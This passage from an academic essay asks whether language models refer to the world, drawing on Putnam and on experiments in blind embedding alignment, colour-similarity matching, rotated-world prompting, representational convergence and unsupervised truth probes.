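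The example shows that a mind can refer without seeing or touching anything it talks about. It doesn't show that a language model can, because our judgement that Izzy refers may depend on our belief that he has intentions, such as wanting to get out. People who think reference requires intentions will say that Izzy refers and the model does not, while people who think belonging to a chain of use is enough will say that both do. They disagree about what reference requires of any speaker, human or machine.

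Putnam had another reason for denying that a text-only machine refers: it would go on using the word "apple" in the same way if there were no apples left. A trained model whose parameters no longer change will likewise go on naming Warsaw as Poland's capital even if the capital moves. But a letter about apples is still about apples if the orchard burns down after someone posts it. Insensitivity to later changes makes a model out of date, which is a reason to distrust its output but hardly a reason to deny that the output is about the world.

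### Models that see and act

By 2026 the leading systems could also accept images, search the web, run programs and operate other software. A system that looks up the capital of Poland before it answers will learn about the move to Kraków. Bender and Koller's conclusion was about systems trained only on form, so extending it to these newer systems requires further argument.

On the selection account, seeing and acting matter less than one might expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, represents anything beyond what the matching requires, because nothing in its training rewards it for representing the world accurately. They have the same doubt about SayCan, in which a language model breaks spoken requests into steps for a robot. The robot moves through the world, but its successes and failures never change the language model,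 so they give the model's states no new functions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 post about their paper, contrast models trained on text with newer robot systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of movement. Developers select some of such a system's internal states because those states help it act successfully, for instance to pick up a cup. There is good reason to think that a state selected this way represents the cup, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about cups.

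A system with several parts also raises the question of which part, if any, does the representing. A model may write a note to an external memory, search for a document and pass the result to another model. The text-only component may have the same parameters as before, but the whole system can now check whether its statements are true. McDermott would probably have counted the whole system as a robot with sensors and effectors.

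Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the states of a language model may represent things that do not match human concepts, because its training rewards different things from human life. If so, the reference a model's word inherits can differ from what selection makes its internal state represent. A model might inherit the word "cat" from writers who were talking about cats, while the internal state that leads it to produce the word tracks something slightly different, such as what people tend to describe as a cat. Its word would then refer to cats even though its internal state did not exactly represent them. Similarly, Luke wrote about Peano even though everything he believed about him was true of somebody else.

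## Experiments on how far relational structure narrows interpretation

Hayes hoped that a dense enough set of axioms would have only models that resemble the everyday world. Researchers can use neural networks to measure how far a rich structure narrows its interpretation. A network represents each word, sentence or picture by a list of numbers called an embedding, and items that it processes in similar ways have embeddings close together. A table of the distances between embeddings does not reveal what any of them stands for. Researchers can take one table from a network trained on text and another from a network trained on pictures, hide the labels, and try to match words to pictures using only the distances.

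### Matching by distances alone

Suppose one network has embeddings for four photographs, and another has embeddings for the words "cat", "dog", "horse" and "aeroplane". There are 24 ways to pair the photographs with the words. For each pairing, we compare the distance between any two photographs with the distance between their two words, square the difference, and add up the six results. The two sets of distances agree best under the pairing with the smallest total.

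| Photographs | Distance between them | Distance between the words if 1 is "cat", 2 "dog", 3 "horse", 4 "aeroplane" | The same with "cat" and "dog" exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Total of squared differences | | 2 | 6 |

Every other pairing has a total above 2. Exchanging "cat" and "aeroplane" raises the total to 98. We can therefore find the best pairing without looking at the photographs, even though the two tables differ in two places.

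Now let the four items be the compass directions. In both systems, neighbouring directions such as north and east are 1 apart, and opposite directions are 2 apart. The correct pairing has a total of 0, but so do the pairing that turns every direction by a quarter circle and the one that swaps east and west. The directions form a ring of four, which has eight symmetries, so eight pairings fit perfectly, and measuring the distances more precisely would not rule any of them out. If we learn which item is north, two pairings remain, and if we also learn which is east, only one remains.

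The search becomes difficult as the number of items grows. Two sets of ten items can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, which a computer can check one by one, but two sets of a hundred can be paired in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways. Computer scientists call this the quadratic assignment problem, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best pairing.

### Words, pictures and sounds

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked how children learn names for things that nobody has labelled for them. They built one system of concepts from web text, one from about nine million photographs and one from two million short sound clips. In each system, concepts that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. They then generated thousands of ways to pair the concepts of one system with those of another, from nearly all wrong to entirely right,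 and checked whether more accurate pairings also made the similarities between concepts match better across the two systems.

With ten concepts from text and pictures, the agreement between the tables was a poor guide to accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.16. The correlation rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Each additional concept gives every other concept one more relation that can distinguish it. Wrongly exchanging two concepts of the same kind, such as pear and apple, lowered the agreement by 0.16% on average, while exchanging two of different kinds, such as pear and violin, lowered it by 1.31%.

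Roads and Love found that adding a third system, sounds, to text and pictures helped most when there were few concepts. They scored alignment from 0, where every wrong pairing fits better than the right one, to 1, where none does. With ten concepts, text and pictures scored 0.50, and adding sounds raised this to 0.61. They also found that the words children learn earliest are easier to align than words chosen at random.

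Roads and Love tested whether the correct pairing scores well but did not search for it. People and programs had also labelled the photographs and clips, so both systems began with human categories. A version that started from pixels still aligned fairly well with text.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, carried out the search. They used collections of pictures sorted into classes such as "frog" and "truck". For each class, they averaged the embeddings of all its pictures and, separately, the embeddings of several phrases that name it. With ten classes, a program could check every pairing. Random pairing gets 10% of the classes right, and most combinations of networks did better. DINOv2, a vision network that learns from pictures without labels or captions, did best, with 80% on one collection and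 100% on another.

A pairing with close to the lowest possible disagreement can still be mostly wrong. In one comparison, disagreement averaged 1.81 for random pairings and was 0.32 for the best pairing. A common shortcut found pairings that averaged 0.55, but these matched only 38% of the classes correctly.

For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues first selected classes on which the two networks agreed well, then matched those. Some selections of up to about 40 classes gave accurate results, but accuracy fell as they added more classes. They needed the correct pairing to make the selection, so the result shows that such groups of classes exist but not how to find them without knowing the pairing. Schnaus and colleagues name symmetry as one obstacle to a general method. Another is that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, hardly appear in pictures.

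### Colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared language models with people. They had asked 426 people with ordinary colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked, with pairs drawn from 93 colours. They asked two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for the same ratings, identifying each colour only by its web colour code. A program then tried to match the colours in two tables of ratings without labels showing which colour was which.

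| Compared with people who have ordinary colour vision | Correlation when the labels are known | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB, a standard formula for colour differences | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Chance | | 1.1% |

The correlations suggest that GPT-4 and the LAB formula are about equally close to human judgement. Blind matching shows a large difference between them, because it succeeds only if the fine details of the two tables agree. Colour-blind people's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with those of people with ordinary vision, but the program could match only 7.5% of the colours.

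The result also shows that human colour judgements are not symmetrical. If swapping red and green and adjusting the other colours left all the differences unchanged, the program could not have told red from green.

The study does not show where GPT-4's ratings come from. Kawakita and colleagues had access only to its answers, not its embeddings. They point out that GPT-4 may have learned from pictures as well as text, and that the people and the models probably shared an English-language background. Williams reports that Mostafa Abdou and colleagues had examined the internal states of earlier models that learned only from text. The distances between these states for colour words corresponded to perceived differences between the colours, but only modestly.

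### Translating between text embeddings

Embedding networks turn text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that can be used to search documents by meaning. Two networks usually give the same sentence unrelated lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between two networks' embeddings without showing it two embeddings of the same text. One network embedded a million passages, and the other embedded a million different ones.

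The translator was trained to meet several requirements. Its translated embeddings had to be hard to tell from genuine ones, as judged by a second program that tried to separate the two. Translating an embedding and then translating it back had to return roughly the original, and the distances among passages had to stay about the same after translation. When the researchers dropped any one of these requirements for a particular pair of networks, the translator stopped working.

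To test it, they translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings in the other network belonged to the same passage. Across twenty combinations of five text networks, it did in 82% to 100% of cases. An existing matching method, which was given the candidates in advance, got almost none right when the networks had different designs.

The translator needed a lot of data. For one pair of networks, it got 92% right with a million embeddings from each. When it had 50,000 from one of the networks, it got 81% right, and with 10,000 it got 1%. It was also less reliable on kinds of text it hadn't learned from. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the networks. When one of the networks was CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

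Jha and colleagues were mainly concerned with security. Someone who steals a database of embeddings, but not the documents or the network that made them, could translate the embeddings into those of a familiar network and recover part of the text. For some networks, this revealed information from as many as 80% of a sample of company emails.

### Rotated worlds

In all these experiments, a separate program used the match between two structures. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, had earlier tested whether a language model could use such a match itself. They gave models a few examples that connected words with grid positions or colour codes, then asked about words the examples had left out. For instance, a model might see grids labelled "north" and "east" and then have to label one that showed south.

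A model could succeed by remembering web pages that list colour codes. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also tested rotated worlds, in which every direction or colour moved to a new place but kept all its relations to the others. They compare this to somebody lost in the woods. If you point her east and tell her that it is north, she will infer that south is to the west. In a third condition, they assigned the words to places at random, which destroyed the relations.

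GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had three attempts at each answer. These are its success rates on words that the examples had left out:

| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Scrambled world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 64% | 65% | 21% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |

The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", but this applied in every condition. Smaller models did much worse. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the result as evidence that the model did not simply look up stored pairs of codes and names, because those pairs would not have helped in a rotated world.

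GPT-3 had learned enough structure from text to extend a few examples to new cases, and it did this equally well whether the examples gave true compass directions or rotated ones. The relations it had learned therefore did not distinguish the real compass from one rotated by 90 degrees. The examples determined which way was north, much as fixing two names in Sloman's triangle determined the rest.

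GPT-3 is now several generations old, and its scores are of historical interest. In the colour study, GPT-4 matched nearly eight times as many colours as GPT-3.5, which gives some idea of how fast this ability improved. Repeating the rotated-worlds test with the leading models of 2026 would show less about what text alone can teach, because they also take in images.

### Do networks converge on one representation?

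In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they grow, whatever kind of data they learn from, because they all model the same world. In one test, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours among the pictures and, separately, among the captions, and counted how many appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for stronger language models.

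If the hypothesis is true, blind matching should become easier as networks improve. Two studies from 2026 give reasons for doubt. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some common measures of similarity increase with network size even if the networks have nothing in common. Longer embeddings produce more chance similarity when the number of samples stays the same. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

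They correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, recomputing the score each time, and counting only the similarity that exceeds what shuffling produces. After this correction, the growing similarity in overall structure largely disappeared. Networks still agreed about which items are neighbours, though not about how far apart the neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that measures of neighbours and measures of overall structure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

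Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the only other vehicles. With millions of items, the vision network finds cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. As the number of items grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the share of neighbours common to the vision network and the language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Two vision networks, or two language models, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections.

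Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including some much newer than those in the original study. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models no longer followed the trend towards closer agreement with vision networks. Longer descriptions of the pictures improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Even at that length, language models and vision networks agreed far less about the full ordering of distances than two vision networks did.

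Koepke and colleagues say that the successful blind matches come from restricted settings. Schnaus and colleagues, for example, matched whole classes, and averaging all the pictures in a class removes the detail on which the networks disagree. Distances can therefore be used to match a word to pictures of animals, and sometimes to pictures of cats, but they are unlikely to identify a particular picture among millions.

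### Looking for truth by consistency

The experiments so far match one table of distances with another. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a single distinction, between true and false, inside a language model by using only a relation that truth must satisfy. If a statement is true, its negation is false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), they turned each question into two texts, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and recorded the model's internal state after each. They then trained a probe, a small program that converts an internal state into a number between 0 and 1, to make this quantity as small as possible:

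(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term is 0 if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The researchers trained the probe without using the correct answers. Over six models and ten sets of questions, its answers were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than those the models gave when prompted directly.

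This condition cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, because a consistent probe that gives high numbers to true statements satisfies it exactly as well as one that gives high numbers to false statements. Sloman found the same ambiguity in a computer's "and". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever direction did better. Statements with "and" could settle which direction corresponds to truth, since "P and Q" is never true unless both parts are.

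A more damaging problem is that many other distinctions satisfy the condition too. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved this for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions a country. Suppose a probe gives 1 to the "yes" text and 0 to the "no" text for every question that mentions a country, and the reverse for every other question. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the total loss is 0, the lowest possible value, even though the probe's output has nothing to do with whether the answers are true.

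This proof allows the probe to be any function. Burns and colleagues used a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, which can express only some features. But then the way the network happens to arrange its states, rather than consistency, rules out the other features.

Farquhar and colleagues showed that the problem also occurs in practice. They added one of two irrelevant words to each text at random, and the method detected which word had been added instead of which answer was correct. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to detect what Alice thought.

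Adding more logical requirements would exclude features such as whether a sentence mentions a country, but not the opinions of a character with consistent, false beliefs. Frege's objection to Hilbert applies here, because a set of sentences can be free of contradiction without being true.

Later methods rely on more than logic. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), search for a set of answers in which the model can predict each answer from all the others, and then train the model on that set. This worked as well as training on correct answers for checking solutions to mathematics problems and for questions about common misconceptions. It failed to get the model to pick out poems that mention the sun, an arbitrary preference that was not salient to the model. The method thus finds a distinction that is already salient in the model. Salience plays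 a role similar to that of eligibility in Lewis's account, except that it depends on the model and not on nature.

Truth may not be the most salient distinction in a set of questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Callum Canavan and colleagues built sets in which another feature was more salient, sets in which one answer was much more common than the other, and sets in which some questions had no well-defined answer. None of the methods they tried was reliable on any of these sets.

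### What a match is evidence of

Newman's objection does not make these results trivial, because a match can fail when the relations are fixed beforehand. The matching experiments fix them as distances between embeddings or ratings of difference. Matching did fail for the LAB formula, and it largely failed for the ratings of colour-blind people.

But a match between two networks does not show that either of them refers to anything. Even if distances alone pair the word "cat" with the pictures of cats, we can still ask what the vision network's embeddings of these pictures are about. If we reinterpret both networks under the same permutation of the things in the world, the distances stay the same and the pairing fits exactly as well.

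Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that blind matching experiments support at least weak reference. Weak reference connects words with some other representation of the world, while strong reference connects them with the world itself. Programs can build a bilingual dictionary by matching the embeddings of words in two languages, without any translated examples. He thinks this would be impossible if language models had learned only how pieces of text relate to one another.

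The conclusion is reasonable, but weak reference is a relation between two representations, and Bender and Koller questioned the connection between representations and things such as coconuts. The dictionaries may also require only relations within each language, since a program can match English and German texts if their internal patterns are similar.

Søgaard adds that names probably refer through chains of speakers and colour words through structure, so a language model's words may refer in both ways. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat a match in structure as one of five conditions on representation, along with others such as carrying information about the world and influencing what the system does. They think language models meet all five.

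Williams requires that the system itself use the match. His example is place cells in rats' brains, each of which is active when the rat is in a particular location. The connections among these cells match the layout of the places, and there are models of how the rat uses this match to plan a route. In the blind matching experiments, the researchers' search program uses the match, but neither of the two networks does. GPT-3 in the rotated worlds comes closer to meeting Williams's condition, because its success depended on the match between what it had learned and the world in the prompt.

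Roads and Love explain the match by a common cause. Text, pictures and sounds are different views of one reality, so systems built from them have similar structures. A random pairing of ten classes is entirely right only once in 3.6 million attempts, so chance is not a serious alternative when the pairing is perfect. If so, the match is evidence that something in the world shaped both networks, which answers the suggestion that a language model's structure has nothing to do with cats.

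The common cause could still be human choices and descriptions more than the cats themselves, since people chose what to photograph and wrote the text. The text networks in Jha and colleagues' study may match because they learned from similar writing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without an account of what fixes the content of a network's states, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for representation. DINOv2 is the best evidence against a purely linguistic source, because it learned from pictures without text, although people took those pictures.

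Even if the world is the source of the match, causes connect the models to the world, and the match is only evidence of that connection. A language model from Earth would match a vision network trained on photographs from Putnam's Twin Earth, where the lakes look like ours but contain no H₂O, just as well as it would match one trained on photographs from Earth.
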